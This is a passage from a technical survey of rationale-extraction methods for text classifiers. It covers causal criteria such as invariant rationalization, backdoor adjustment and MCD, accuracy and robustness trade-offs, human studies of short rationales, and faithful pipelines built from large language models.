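Environments that differ only slightly aren't much better. In the three-sentence example, using the overall verdict as the rationale gives a gap of only about 0.001 nats, compared with a prediction loss of about 0.3. Random error in training could easily hide a gap that small. The planted punctuation gives a gap of about 0.03 nats, nearly 30 times as large, so it was much easier to detect.

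Environments can also differ in ways that do not rule out a spurious feature. In the example, the second environment changes only how often the smell sentence is positive. The overall verdict alone violates the condition, but the verdict and the smell sentence together satisfy it, because the probability of a positive rating given both sentences is the same in both environments. The pair also predicts the rating better than the smell sentence alone. To exclude the verdict from a longer rationale, the link between rating and verdict would itself have to vary, as the link between label and punctuation did on IMDB.

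The beer environments also violate the theory's assumption that the environment has no direct link to the label. Chang and colleagues assigned reviews to environments by the error in predicting the target rating, so the environment depends on the label by construction. The method still improved the rationales, but the proof doesn't explain why.

*D-Separation for Causal Self-Explanation* objects that researchers must know which features are misleading before they can divide the data into suitable environments, and that any division addresses only a limited number of these features. It cites a theoretical result that it is nearly impossible to divide a dataset in a way that eliminates all of them. The approach is more practical when researchers already suspect a particular bias. For example, *Mitigating Biases in Toxic Language Detection through Invariant Rationalization* (2021) applies it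 to toxic-language classifiers.

### Backdoor adjustment

Another approach aims to remove the common cause that makes two features correlate. *D-Separation for Causal Self-Explanation* gives an example in which half of all beers come from a reputable brand. Reputable brands get a positive sentence about taste 90% of the time and, independently, a positive sentence about smell 90% of the time. For other brands, both figures are 10%. The smell rating agrees with the smell sentence 90% of the time.

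Taste has no influence on the smell rating here, but a positive taste sentence still implies a 75.6% chance of a positive smell rating, because it suggests a good brand. The brand is a *confounder*, a common cause of both. *Backdoor adjustment* removes its effect by calculating the probability separately for each brand type $u$ and averaging over how common the types are:

$$P(Y \mid do(T)) = \sum_u P(Y \mid T, u)\, P(u).$$

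The notation $do(T)$ means that someone sets the taste sentence by hand instead of observing it. The chance of a positive rating is 82% for reputable brands and 18% for others, regardless of the taste sentence. The average is 50% whichever taste sentence is set, so the taste sentence has no effect on the rating.

This calculation requires data on the brand. The derivation in *Single World Intervention Graphs as Distributions* (2026) shows that the formula holds only if the variables adjusted for account for the entire non-causal link. *Causal reasoning in typical computer vision tasks* (2023) calls backdoor adjustment useless when the confounder is unavailable.

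In *Interventional Rationalization*, Yue, Liu and colleagues (2023) nevertheless apply it to rationales without observing the confounder. In their example, a defendant punches someone in a fight over a trivial matter, and the victim falls, hits his head and later dies. The correct charge is manslaughter, but a classifier may choose intentional homicide, which is more common and often appears with words about violence and death. Yue and colleagues attribute this error to a "context prior" that influences the text, the rationale and the label. Because this prior can't be observed, they use the set of labels in its place.

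Their method, Inter-RAT, represents each label $i$ by a vector $c_i$. For word $j$, with internal vector $e_j$, the selector computes the probability of keeping the word as

$$P(m_j \mid do(X)) \approx \text{softmax}\Big(W_1 e_j + W_2 \sum_i \lambda_{ij}\, P(c_i)\, c_i\Big),$$

where $\lambda_{ij}$ measures how similar the word is to label $i$, $P(c_i)$ is the label's share of the training data, and $W_1$ and $W_2$ are learned weights. The predictor makes a similar adjustment. The rest of the objective is the usual prediction loss with penalties on length and continuity.

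The predictor's adjustment is meant for rationales that are longer than the real evidence and so include misleading words. On the beer palate task, removing the adjustment made little difference to predictions when rationales were short. As the length limit rose, the full model kept improving, while the model without the adjustment improved slowly and sometimes got worse.

This method probably doesn't remove a confounder, though. Yue and colleagues justify the substitution by treating the labels as partly observed *effects* of the confounder. But adjusting for an effect of the brand, such as the price of the beer, generally removes only part of the correlation that the brand causes. A trained selector also computes the rationale from the text alone, so there is no confounding between the two. A text gets the same rationale whether it was edited by hand or found in the data, so $P(R \mid do(X))$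 already equals $P(R \mid X)$. In practice, the formula gives the network extra information about how words relate to labels and how common each label is. That may well improve rationales, but the improvement wouldn't confirm the causal argument.

### Independence from the dropped text

The method in *D-Separation for Causal Self-Explanation* needs neither environments nor a confounder. In a causal graph, arrows run from causes to effects. A set of variables *d-separates* two others if it blocks every path between them. A variable in the set blocks a path that runs through it, unless two arrows on the path point into it. A variable with two such arrows blocks the path only if neither it nor any of its effects is in the set.

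In the brand example, the path from taste to the smell rating runs through the brand and the smell sentence. Including the smell sentence in the rationale blocks it. The paper proves that if the label has no causal effect on the text, the rationale d-separates the label from the dropped text exactly when it contains every direct cause of the label. Its criterion, minimum conditional dependence (MCD), therefore makes the label as independent as possible of the complement, given the rationale:

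$$\min_R\; D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P(Y \mid X)\,\|\,P(Y \mid R)\big).$$

One predictor learns to classify both full texts and rationales. The selector then learns to choose rationales for which the predictor's output matches its output for the full text, with penalties on the rationale's length and discontinuity. DMR also compares these two outputs, but only to train its predictor.

The paper presents MCD as an alternative to MMI, but the two have the same optimum. If the probabilities are exact, the average divergence is

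$$H(Y \mid R) - H(Y \mid X) = I(Y; X) - I(Y; R).$$

The selector does not affect $I(Y; X)$, so minimising this objective is the same as maximising $I(Y; R)$, which corresponds to Yu and colleagues' sufficiency condition. Any advantage must therefore come from training. The paper describes the problem with correlated features as one of local optima, much like interlocking. A predictor that also trains on full texts is less likely to get stuck in such an optimum.

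*Is the MMI Criterion Necessary for Interpretability?* (2024) looks at the complement instead. It argues that removing a spurious feature leaves the label's distribution unchanged, just as removing noise does, while removing a cause changes it. The method, called MRD, therefore maximises the difference that removing the rationale makes:

$$\max_R\; D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P(Y \mid X)\,\|\,P(Y \mid R^c)\big).$$

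On average this equals $H(Y \mid R^c) - H(Y \mid X)$, so MRD rewards comprehensiveness, as the three-player game does. The brand example shows how the three criteria differ. All values are in nats.

| Rationale | MMI (higher is better) | MCD (lower is better) | MRD (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither sentence | 0 | 0.368 | 0 |
| Taste only | 0.138 | 0.231 | 0 |
| Smell only | 0.368 | 0 | 0.231 |
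| Both | 0.368 | 0 | 0.368 |

Under MMI and MCD, an untrained selector gains by choosing the taste sentence, which can lead it to a local optimum. MRD does not reward choosing the taste sentence alone, because the smell sentence in the complement still determines the prediction. This supports the paper's claim that MRD treats spurious features as noise, but the claim fails once the selector has chosen the smell sentence. The taste sentence is then the best remaining predictor in the complement, so MRD rewards adding it, and only the length limit can keep it out.

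### Results on unfiltered beer reviews

The table compares the rationales' overlap with human annotations (F1) on the unfiltered reviews. Each cell gives the scores for rationales of about 10%, 20% and 30% of the text.

| Method | Appearance | Aroma | Palate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 model | 23.6 / 42.0 / 30.5 | 37.6 / 43.5 / 36.4 | 24.0 / 27.8 / 22.6 |
| INVRAT | 36.2 / 62.8 / 53.4 | 40.1 / 37.5 / 33.8 | 39.5 / 33.5 / 32.3 |
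| Inter-RAT | 54.6 / 68.6 / 60.8 | 51.1 / 52.8 / 49.6 | 40.2 / 36.4 / 32.8 |
| FR | 52.6 / 79.6 / 62.3 | 52.1 / 65.2 / 49.9 | 42.3 / 45.3 / 34.6 |
| MCD | 63.9 / 82.3 / 73.4 | 65.8 / 72.8 / 60.4 | 53.1 / 50.5 / 42.9 |

MCD is best in every comparison. When it selected 10% of the text, 94.2% of the words it chose for appearance were in the annotated passages. The 2024 paper reports that MRD improved overlap by up to 10.4% over several MMI-based methods across six datasets.

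The comparison is not entirely fair because the models were trained on data with different class balances. The first three rows come from Yue and colleagues, who trained on about 20 positive appearance reviews for every negative one. The MCD paper copied those results but balanced the classes for its own model. FR, which shares an encoder between selector and predictor, has no mechanism for avoiding spurious correlations, yet it beat Inter-RAT in eight of nine comparisons. Part of the difference may therefore come from the training data or from more stable training in general.

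Another result suggests that MCD mainly improves training. On filtered appearance reviews, where correlations between aspects are weaker, the 2016 model's F1 fell from 72.3 with small recurrent networks to 14.7 with BERT. FR's fell from 82.8 to 29.8, while MCD's rose from 80.1 to 87.1. Spurious correlations between aspects can't easily explain a difference that large. The paper cautions that results with pre-trained models are very sensitive to the settings.

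### What makes a rationale "causal"?

According to *Differentiable Causal Backdoor Discovery* (2020), observational data directly show only which values occur together, and any adjustment has to rely on a causal graph. Each of these papers assumes its graph rather than inferring it from the reviews, and the graphs are not all the same.

Chang and colleagues include an arrow from the smell rating to the overall verdict, but the proof for MCD rules out any arrow from the label to the text. If Chang and colleagues are right, a rationale can make the label independent of the dropped text only by including the verdict, so MCD would select the sentence that INVRAT should exclude. The planted punctuation on IMDB also depends on the label. MCD and MRD, if followed exactly, would favor keeping it unless the rest of the review already determined the label.

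The MCD paper supports its graph by saying that annotators assign the smell label after reading the comments on smell. But the drinkers who wrote the reviews also gave the ratings. It seems more natural to say that the drinker's opinion caused both the comments and the rating. In that case no sentence causes the rating, and "causal rationale" can only mean a passage about the right aspect.

Even a correct graph doesn't guarantee that the data will identify the cause. Verma and Pearl (2013), in *Causal Networks*, show that d-separation in a graph implies independence in the data. MCD relies on the converse, because it measures independence and infers that the rationale contains the causes. Geiger and Pearl (2013), in *On the Logic of Causal Models*, prove that every graph has some distribution with exactly the independencies the graph implies, but other distributions can have more. If the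 taste sentence always agreed with the smell sentence, conditioning on either one would make the label independent of the other, and MCD couldn't identify which was the cause. *On Causal Rationalization* describes this as a general weakness of association-based methods, which can't identify the true rationale when several candidates are highly correlated.

The experiments support some conclusions even without a causal graph. INVRAT predicted well when the planted punctuation pointed to the wrong label, which is direct evidence that it didn't depend on that punctuation. Overlap with human annotations shows that a selector found passages about the right aspect. Neither result shows that those passages caused the rating.

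### Faithful explanations of a biased model

A rationale can be faithful even if it consists of misleading features. On IMDB, the 2016 model highlighted the planted punctuation because its predictor used it. Chang and colleagues and the MCD paper both acknowledge that such rationales may accurately reflect how the model behaves. Such rationales are also useful, since a developer who sees commas highlighted in most reviews has good reason to distrust the model.

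If the network uses a spurious feature, a faithful explanation should show it. Suppose the developer removed the commas from the displayed rationales but left the predictor unchanged. The rationales would look better, but the model would still fail when the punctuation changed, and users would have no warning. *Breaking Free from MMI* replaces mutual information with a criterion based on which parts of the input the network uses.

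INVRAT and MCD don't merely hide the feature, because they change what the predictor receives, but the selector still reads the full text. It could learn that praise for the taste predicts a high smell rating, then keep the most favourable words about smell whenever the taste sentence is positive. This would be another case of Jacovi and Goldberg's dominant selector, even though the rationale would match the human annotations perfectly. MCD might encourage this, because its selector has to reproduce the prediction made from the full text, which may itself depend on taste.

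On IMDB, changing the punctuation tested the selector and predictor together, and INVRAT passed. The beer experiments did not include an equivalent test, which would rewrite only the sentence about taste and check whether the predicted smell rating changes.

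## What does the selection step cost, and whom does it help?

A rationale can only contain words from the input. That suits a beer review, where a reader can point to the phrase that justifies a rating, but some answers depend on knowledge that the text doesn't state. *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales* (Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith, 2020) gives the example of a multiple-choice question: "While eating a hamburger with friends, what are people trying to do?" The right answer is "have fun", and the alternatives are "tasty" and "indigestion". A selector could keep "with friends", but that phrase explains the answer only to someone who already knows that people usually meet their friends to enjoy themselves.

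Other answers depend on how two parts of a text relate. In another of their examples, one sentence describes a woman standing behind a laughing child in a swing, and the other describes a young mother playing with her daughter. The correct label is "neutral", because the woman may not be the child's mother. Highlighting "woman" and "mother" shows which words to compare, but not why the comparison is inconclusive. A select-then-predict model can still score well on such pairs. On e-SNLI, the source of this example, Carton and colleagues' unsupervised selector lowered accuracy by less than one point, so a small drop in accuracy doesn't mean that the rationale explains much.

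Jacovi and Goldberg doubt that a summary of the text is relevant to inference or to "agreement classification". They presumably mean grammatical agreement, as in deciding whether a verb should be singular or plural. Given "The keys to the cabinet", a selector could keep "keys" and the predictor would answer "plural". The hard part is recognising that "keys" rather than "cabinet" is the subject, and the selector does this without any explanation.

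### Pipelines on reasoning tasks

People can supply a missing step by explaining the answer in their own words. Wiegreffe and colleagues tested whether a faithful-by-construction pipeline works with written explanations instead of extracted words. They fine-tuned T5, a language model that turns one text into another, on human explanations for e-SNLI and for two versions of CoS-E, the commonsense question dataset.

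In their pipeline, one T5 that was not trained on the labels writes an explanation. A second T5 predicts the label from only that explanation, except on CoS-E, where it also sees the answer choices. They compared this pipeline with a joint model, a single T5 that outputs both the label and an explanation.

| Accuracy | e-SNLI | CoS-E, three choices | CoS-E, five choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label only, no explanation | 91.0% | 69.2% | 61.8% |
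| Joint model | 90.8% | 64.8% | 55.6% |
| Pipeline | 89.1% | 53.5% | 45.5% |
| Predictor given only the human explanation | 97.7% | 84.8% | 68.6% |
| Predictor given the input and the human explanation | 98.7% | 90.4% | 80.8% |

The pipeline scored 10 to 11 points lower than the joint model on the commonsense questions. Part of the loss comes from poor explanations. The model that writes them has never trained on labels, so it has to work out the answer by itself before it can explain it. When Wiegreffe and colleagues gave the pipeline's predictor the joint model's explanations, its accuracy on the five-choice questions rose from 45.5% to 53.2%.

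The predictor in the pipeline also doesn't get the question. Even with human explanations, it scored 12 points lower on the five-choice questions without the question text. Someone who writes "Usually a hamburger with friends indicates a good time" assumes that the reader has the question too. On e-SNLI the gap was only one point, probably because the annotators were told to write self-contained explanations.

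Wiegreffe and colleagues conclude that a faithful-by-construction pipeline isn't ideal for reasoning tasks. But the joint model's explanations weren't very good either. On the five-choice questions, adding them to the input lowered a label predictor's accuracy by 6 points compared with the question alone. The pipeline's explanations lowered it by 13 points, while human explanations raised it by 19.

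The joint model's architecture does not guarantee any connection between its explanation and its label, so Wiegreffe and colleagues tested for one. When they added random noise to the input, labels and explanations broke down at about the same noise level. Hiding the words that mattered most for the label damaged the explanations more than hiding random words did. They present both properties as necessary for faithfulness, but a model could have both and still give misleading explanations.

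These experiments used a small model and written explanations, so they don't measure how much accuracy a model would lose on the same questions if it saw only extracted words. Paranjape and colleagues, whose model selects whole sentences, left e-SNLI and CoS-E out of their experiments, partly because the answers often require common sense.

### Accuracy on ordinary classification

When the evidence is in the text, selection usually lowers accuracy by a few points, though the same loss can look much larger as a relative increase in error. In the film-review experiment of Jain and colleagues, the jointly trained model scored 8 F1 points lower than the model given the full text, so its error was 0.13 rather than 0.05, an increase of 160%.

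Jacovi and Goldberg collected such increases from their own and earlier experiments. They used the rationale lengths from previous work where they could, and 20% of the text otherwise.

| Increase in error over full text | 2016 model | HardKuma | FRESH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentences, two classes | 23% | 3% | 90% |
| IMDB film reviews | 22% | 13% | 15% |
| AGNews | 33% | 199% | 50% |
| Evidence Inference | 37% | 85% | 10% |
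| MultiRC | 31% | 75% | 0% |
| Film reviews (ERASER) | 160% | – | 20% |
| Beer reviews | 38% | 14% | – |

Readers can't use the table to rank the methods, because the underlying networks differ between experiments. For example, HardKuma's increase was 3% on film-review sentences but 310% in Jain and colleagues' comparison, which used it without tuning.

Shen, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Are Shortest Rationales the Best Explanations for Human Understanding?*, report almost no drop in F1 for LimitedInk, a model that keeps a preset share of the text. It scored 0.90 on film reviews with half of the text and 0.91 with all of it, 0.67 on MultiRC with either half or all, and 0.90 on FEVER with 40% and 0.89 with all. These scores are somewhat optimistic because they trained a separate model for each of five lengths from 10% to 50% and reported the one that did best on the test set. Keeping half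 of a review is also a far weaker restriction than keeping 7% to 14%, as Lei and colleagues did in 2016.

Shortening the text doesn't have to lower accuracy. Paranjape and colleagues trained and tested a predictor only on sentences that people had marked as evidence, and it beat the full-text classifier on all five ERASER tasks they tried. It scored 97.0 against 91.0 on film reviews, 76.6 against 66.8 on MultiRC, and 85.9 against 65.6 on BoolQ.

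Some of that gain may be artificial. The annotators knew the answer when they chose the sentences, and on BoolQ the full-text classifier received only one window of each article, picked for its word overlap with the question. Still, the result fits Jacovi and Goldberg's view that accuracy drops because the selector is an imperfect summariser. They also point out that people can mark the reasons for a decision without making worse decisions, so users may not expect an explanation to reduce accuracy.

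### Distracting text

A selector might make up for this drawback by protecting the predictor from irrelevant or misleading text. Chen, He and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Can Rationalization Improve Robustness?* by inserting one sentence into each test example without changing the correct answer. The models had not trained on such insertions.

Adding a string of random words or a random sentence from Wikipedia lowered scores by only about one or two points. Adding sentences written to mislead lowered them much more. For example, "The tea looks horrible" might be added to a positive beer review, or "Jason Bourne was unmarried" to a FEVER passage supporting the claim that Jennifer Lopez was married.

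The table shows scores before and after these misleading insertions, averaged over placing the sentence at the start and at the end. All the models use BERT. The bottleneck model is from Paranjape and colleagues, and SPECTRA is the selector without random sampling. Scores are accuracy, except for SQuAD, where models find the answer in a passage and the score is F1.

| Dataset | Full text | Bottleneck model | SPECTRA |
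|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 90.7 → 77.9 | 87.8 → 82.6 | 84.0 → 76.5 |
| MultiRC | 70.7 → 63.0 | 65.4 → 63.6 | 63.8 → 63.3 |
| SQuAD | 87.2 → 59.1 | 77.1 → 56.5 | 65.5 → 45.5 |
| Beer appearance | 93.8 → 59.5 | 93.8 → 88.0 | 95.4 → 89.7 |
| Hotel cleanliness | 99.5 → 79.3 | 94.0 → 59.3 | 94.5 → 51.3 |

Chen and colleagues judge robustness by how much a model's score drops under attack, and by that measure the selectors beat the full-text model on four of the five datasets. The selectors compare less favourably on final scores. On SQuAD, both still scored below the full-text model after the attack because they had started so much lower. On MultiRC, all three models ended within a point of one another. Both selectors ended with a clear advantage only on beer reviews.

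The hotel result shows how selection can make a model less robust to inserted text. When Chen and colleagues added "My car is dirty" or "My car is clean" to hotel reviews, the bottleneck model's selector kept the adjective 98.5% of the time. It kept "old" or "new" only half of the time. A similar model trained on beer reviews kept "horrible" or "fabulous" only 20.5% of the time when the sentence was about tea. The hotel selector had evidently learned to select words about cleanliness, whatever they described. When the selector keeps "dirty", the predictor has little other text to outweigh the word, whereas a full-text classifier still has the rest of the review.

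The position of the misleading sentence also affects the score. On SQuAD, the bottleneck model's score fell from 77.1 to 40.9 when the sentence came first, but only to 72.1 when it came last.

When the bottleneck model was trained on human evidence marks, its drop grew from 5.2 to 8.8 points on FEVER, from 1.8 to 5.0 on MultiRC and from 20.6 to 30.0 on SQuAD. The supervised selectors found more of the real evidence, but they also kept the misleading sentence more often, 58.7% of the time on MultiRC compared with 35.8% without marks. A plausible explanation is that selectors trained on marks learn to pick sentences that resemble the claim or question, and the misleading sentences are designed to resemble it.

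A simple change to training helped more. Chen and colleagues inserted two random Wikipedia sentences into each training passage and penalised the selector for keeping them. On FEVER, the bottleneck model's accuracy under attack rose from 82.6% to 87.0%. Its selector kept the real evidence and dropped the misleading sentence in 65% of cases, up from 32%, even though the sentences inserted during training were unrelated to the claims.

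These attacks only add whole sentences, and Chen and colleagues didn't design them to exploit a particular model. They expect that attacks based on a model's gradients would probably break every model they tested. *Adversarial Attack for Explanation Robustness of Rationalization Models* (2024) reports that an attack can also change the rationale without changing the prediction, and that training on human marks doesn't prevent this.

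### Do short rationales help readers?

Shen and colleagues used LimitedInk to test whether the shortest rationales are the easiest for people to use. They took 100 film reviews that the model had classified correctly and made ten versions of each. Five were rationales containing 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% or 50% of the text, and the other five were random selections of the same lengths. Ellipses of random length replaced the missing words, so readers couldn't tell how long the review was.

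The readers were 110 crowd workers, who guessed whether each full review was positive or negative and rated their confidence. They completed 1,169 assignments of five reviews each, and nobody got the same review twice.

When shown 10% of the text, people who read the rationales were right 61% of the time, and people who read random text were right 63% of the time. If the assignments were spread evenly, each figure is based on about 580 answers, so the two-point difference could easily be due to chance. The result gives no evidence that the shortest rationales help, but it doesn't show that random text is better.

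Shen and colleagues report a statistically significant difference (p = 0.02), but their test compares how often readers answered "positive" or "negative", not how often they were right. The reported standard deviations, 0.71 and 0.54, are also odd, because they coded the answers as 1 and 2, which can't produce a standard deviation much above 0.5.

Longer rationales helped readers. At 40% of the text, readers' F1 was 0.80 on negative reviews and 0.81 on positive ones, compared with 0.70 and 0.71 for random text. Accuracy levelled off around that length. Most earlier studies had kept only 10% to 30% of the text on the same dataset.

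In the earlier L2X experiment, readers usually agreed with the classifier after seeing only ten words. That seems to contradict this finding, but the L2X result excludes reviews that readers judged neutral, while Shen and colleagues' readers had to choose positive or negative. L2X also selects words individually, so it can pick ten separate opinion words, whereas LimitedInk favours unbroken phrases.

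Jain and colleagues suggest that people who classify documents by hand could save time by reading only the extracted snippet. Given these results, such readers would still make many mistakes on film reviews with 40% of the text. The results offer less guidance on whether to trust a model, because the study included only correct predictions and so doesn't show whether a rationale helps people notice a wrong one.

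### Explaining an ordinary classifier afterwards

A developer who doesn't want to lose accuracy can keep an ordinary classifier and search for a rationale after each prediction. In *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization*, Brinner and Zarrieß do this without training a selector. They train BERT on full film reviews, freeze it, and then adjust a separate mask for each review. Each mask gives the same two altered texts as in their one-network method, $\tilde{x}$ with the rationale kept and the rest faded out, and $\bar{x}$ with the reverse. They look for the mask that minimises

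$$-\log p(c \mid \tilde{x}) + \log p(c \mid \bar{x}) + \text{penalties},$$

where $c$ is the class to explain. The kept text should make the classifier confident in that class, and the remaining text should not. One penalty keeps the mask small, and another favours phrases over scattered words.

The masks matched human evidence better than the output of any other post-hoc method in the comparison. Word overlap (F1) was 0.473, against 0.436 for LIME and 0.428 for a Shapley-value method similar to SHAP. The advantage was larger for whole passages, with an F1 of 0.163 against 0.076 for LIME and 0.079 for the Shapley method. On both faithfulness scores, sufficiency and comprehensiveness, the Shapley method came first and the masks came third. Brinner and Zarrieß didn't include any trained selectors, so the comparison doesn't show whether a select-then-predict model would have found better rationales.

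Because the classifier is fixed, researchers can also change what the mask should show without retraining anything. When Brinner and Zarrieß used the class probability to explain the label for a photograph of an animal, the mask covered only the head and tail, which distinguish that animal from other classes. When they relied mainly on the class's own score, which doesn't depend on the other classes, the mask covered everything that indicated the animal.

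Computing each mask takes hundreds of runs of the classifier, or two to three minutes for one film review. That may be acceptable if someone wants explanations for only a few disputed decisions, whereas a select-then-predict model risks losing accuracy on every prediction.

But this method doesn't guarantee that words outside the mask are excluded from the prediction. As in predict-select-verify, the label comes from the full text, so replacing one of those words can change the label directly. The search also relies on the classifier's response to half-faded words, which never occur in real reviews.

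## Do pipelines built from large language models keep the guarantee?

A large language model can act as both selector and predictor. One call receives the whole text and picks out the relevant parts, and a second call receives only those parts and gives the answer. The program leaves the dropped text out of the second prompt, so the pipeline needs no training on masks and no gradient estimates through them.

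### Selection-Inference

Creswell, Shanahan and Higgins (2022), in *Selection-Inference*, built such a pipeline for puzzles that take several steps of reasoning. Each puzzle has a question $q$ and a context $C$, a list of short statements. At step $t$, the selection call reads the question and the context and picks a few statements $s_t$. The inference call receives only those statements and writes a new one, $f_t$, which the program adds to the context:

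$$s_t = \text{select}(C_t, q), \qquad f_t = \text{infer}(s_t), \qquad C_{t+1} = C_t \cup \{f_t\}.$$

After a fixed number of steps, the last new statement is the answer.

One puzzle asks what color Greg is. Three of the statements matter: "greg is a lion", "brian is a lion" and "brian is white". The others are about swans, frogs and the like. The pipeline takes two steps:

1. The selection call picks the two statements about Brian. From these, the inference call writes that lions are often white.
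2. The selection call picks "greg is a lion" and the new statement about lions. The inference call writes "greg is white".

The input to the model call that produced "greg is white" included neither the question nor the statements about Brian, so a reader can check the answer by comparing each step with the two statements used to produce it.

When Creswell and colleagues let the model write freely in the selection step, it often made up facts. So they had the model score every statement in the context by how likely it was to come next, and the program selected the highest-scoring one. To select a second statement, the program added the first to the prompt and repeated the scoring.

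The model had 7 billion parameters and got five worked examples in each prompt. Over ten tasks, it answered 58.75% of the questions correctly with the pipeline, compared with 41.32% for chain-of-thought prompting, where the model writes out its reasoning before the answer in a single call. A model 40 times as large reached 44.03% with chain-of-thought prompting. The small model scored only 2.94% when it had to answer directly, but comparing the pipeline with that figure exaggerates its benefit, because an answer counted only if its wording matched. The same model scored 57.31% when it only had to rank the possible answers.

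### Knowing when to stop

Some questions need one step and others need five, so a fixed number of steps does not suit them all. Creswell and Shanahan (2022), in *Faithful Reasoning Using Large Language Models*, added a *halter*, a language model that checks after each step whether the latest inference is enough to answer the question. If it is, the halter receives a second prompt with that inference and the answer choices, but not the question, and picks the choice that fits best. If the pipeline reaches its maximum number of steps first, it answers "Unknown".

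In one example, the question is how best to reduce air traffic congestion at a busy airport. After two steps, the pipeline has inferred that congestion usually decreases as an airport gets more runways. The final prompt contains this statement and four choices, one of which is to add runways.

Creswell and Shanahan also fine-tuned the selection model to output only labels such as "sent 3". The program then inserts the corresponding statements, so the model cannot reword them. Finally, they added a search in which the pipeline tries several possible steps, another fine-tuned model estimates how likely each one is to be correct, and the program continues with the best.

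The table shows results on ProofWriter, a set of true-or-false logic problems, and EntailmentBank, a set of school science questions. "Made up" is the share of problems in which the model used a fact that was not in the context.

| Method | Proof Writer: accuracy | EntailmentBank: accuracy (made up) | EntailmentBank with irrelevant statements: accuracy (made up) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One call writes proof and answer | 65.4% | 64.6% (10%) | 7.8% (60%) |
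| Free-form proof, halter and search | 85.4% | 82.9% (18%) | 76.2% (40%) |
| Selection-Inference with halter | 78.3% | 72.4% (1%) | 55.9% (0%) |
| Selection-Inference with halter and search | 88.1% | 83.2% (1%) | 72.9% (0%) |

In the last column, restricting the model to given statements lowered accuracy by about three points and almost eliminated made-up facts. The search raised accuracy by 10 to 17 points but weakens the separation between the calls. Although the inference call never receives the question, the model that ranks the steps does, so that model can rank an inference higher because the inference suits a particular answer.

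Creswell and Shanahan call a chain of steps *connected* if every selected statement comes from the context or from an earlier inference. A connected chain is *valid* if every inference also follows logically from the statements selected for it. Their design ensures that chains are connected, apart from occasional formatting errors, but it can't ensure that they are valid, because a language model writes the inferences. They use "faithful" to mean that the computation mirrors valid logic, which is a different standard from the one used for rationales. If the pipeline displays an invalid inference that it made, it still accurately shows how it reached its answer.

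The accuracy figures are now mainly of historical interest, because developers have since trained models to write long chains of reasoning within a single call, and this has become the usual way to solve multi-step problems. Such a model is far more capable than the 2022 pipeline, but it has access to the question, the full context and all its earlier reasoning while it writes the answer, so no step is restricted to part of the input.

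### Three designs that look alike

A user who sees an answer with a few quoted sentences can't tell how the system produced them. At least three designs give the same display:

| Design | What the model can read while it answers | Can an unquoted sentence affect the answer directly? |
|---|---|---|
| Answer from the selection | Question and selected text | No |
| Quote first, then answer | Question, full text and its own quotations | Yes |
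| Answer first, then quote | Question and full text | Yes |

A pipeline excludes the rest of the input only if the model answers from the selection alone. If the model quotes first and then answers with the full input still in its prompt, the quotations may well influence the answer, but so may the rest of the input. A model that answers first can choose quotations to support what it has already written. The Llama model that Liu and colleagues compared with A2I wrote the label before the rationale.

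After a model quotes passages from a text, a developer can have it answer from that selection by starting a new call that contains only the quotations. The new call must process them from scratch, because vectors stored during the first reading could carry information from unquoted text, as BERT's contextual vectors can.

Slobodkin, Hirsch and colleagues (2024), in *Attribute First, then Generate*, show how easily a design can look stricter than it is. Their system writes summaries of several documents, or long answers to questions, in three stages. It first selects short spans from the documents, then groups the spans into one cluster for each planned sentence, and finally writes the text one sentence at a time. They describe the last stage as maximising

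$$p(s_{i+1} \mid s_{1:i},\, C_{i+1}),$$

the probability of the next sentence given the sentences so far and the next cluster of spans. Read literally, this formula rules out any influence from the rest of the documents. In the implementation, however, the model receives the documents themselves, with markers around the selected spans and the text cut off after the last one. It can still read everything between the spans and before them.

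The spans make an answer easier to check. For questions, the text cited for each sentence averaged 65 tokens, compared with 2,153 for an earlier method that cites whole documents. A separate classifier judged that the cited text supported 78.7% of the sentences, versus 49.8% for the earlier method. For summaries, the rate was lower than the earlier method's (79.5% versus 88.7%), although whole documents are more likely to contain the support for a sentence. Some of the sentences judged unsupported may draw on text around the spans, but the classifier also makes mistakes.

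Passing only the selected spans to the predictor would restore the guarantee, but it would probably lower quality, because a span like "it rose by a third" makes little sense without the sentence before it. The selector would have to choose passages that make sense on their own, or rewrite them, and a rewritten passage could include information from anywhere in the document.

### Searching for evidence after the prediction

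Two systems from 2026 select evidence for a prediction based on the full input. *Tree-of-Evidence* (Nnamdi, Marteau and colleagues, 2026) predicts outcomes for intensive-care patients, such as death in hospital, from 24 hours of measurements and radiology reports. Its model has only 109 million parameters and is not a large language model, but its search for evidence could explain any predictor that accepts incomplete input.

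The model first computes a probability $p_{\text{full}}$ from the whole record. The program then starts with no evidence and adds one piece at a time, either an hour of measurements or a few sentences from a report. It gives each set of evidence $m$ a score of

$$\Pr(\hat{y}_{\text{full}} \mid m) + \lambda\big(1 - |p_{\text{full}} - p(m)|\big) - \mu K(m),$$

where $\hat{y}_{\text{full}}$ is the label predicted from the full record, $p(m)$ is the probability computed from the selected evidence, and $K(m)$ is the number of pieces. Nnamdi and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 1 and $\mu$ to 0.05.

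Suppose the full record gives an 86% risk of death and four pieces of evidence give 80%. The score for those four pieces is $0.80 + 0.94 - 0.20 = 1.54$. A fifth piece that raises the risk to 84% increases the score to 1.57, while one that raises it only to 82% lowers the score to 1.53. An extra piece must therefore bring the prediction at least 2.5 percentage points closer to 86% to avoid lowering the score. Once the prediction passes 86%, raising it further doesn't increase the score, because the second term falls as fast as the first rises.

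This method is much like Jacovi and Goldberg's predict-select-verify, but it uses a search instead of a trained selector. With only five pieces of evidence, the predicted probability of death in hospital was within 4 points of the full-record prediction on average. The five pieces also ranked patients by risk almost as well as the full record, with an AUROC of 0.800 against 0.806. But the user receives the prediction made from the full record. The model also always sees results from chest X-rays and heart traces, so these never appear in the selected evidence. Removing the five selected pieces lowered the model's confidence by only 11 points on average.

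One of the paper's examples shows that persuasive evidence can be irrelevant to the prediction. For a patient with an 86% predicted risk of death, eight hours of measurements raised the search's sufficiency score to 0.840. The search then added a report describing fluid in the lungs, and the score fell slightly to 0.833. Nnamdi and colleagues say that the report gives the prediction a clinically interpretable grounding, but they acknowledge that the predictive signal comes from the measurements. A doctor would probably find the report the most convincing part of the explanation, but adding it did not bring the prediction closer to the original.

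A long search is also a useful sign that a prediction may be wrong. In the main dataset, the search used up its evidence budget on 30.2% of the false alarms, compared with 7.2% of the correct predictions of death.

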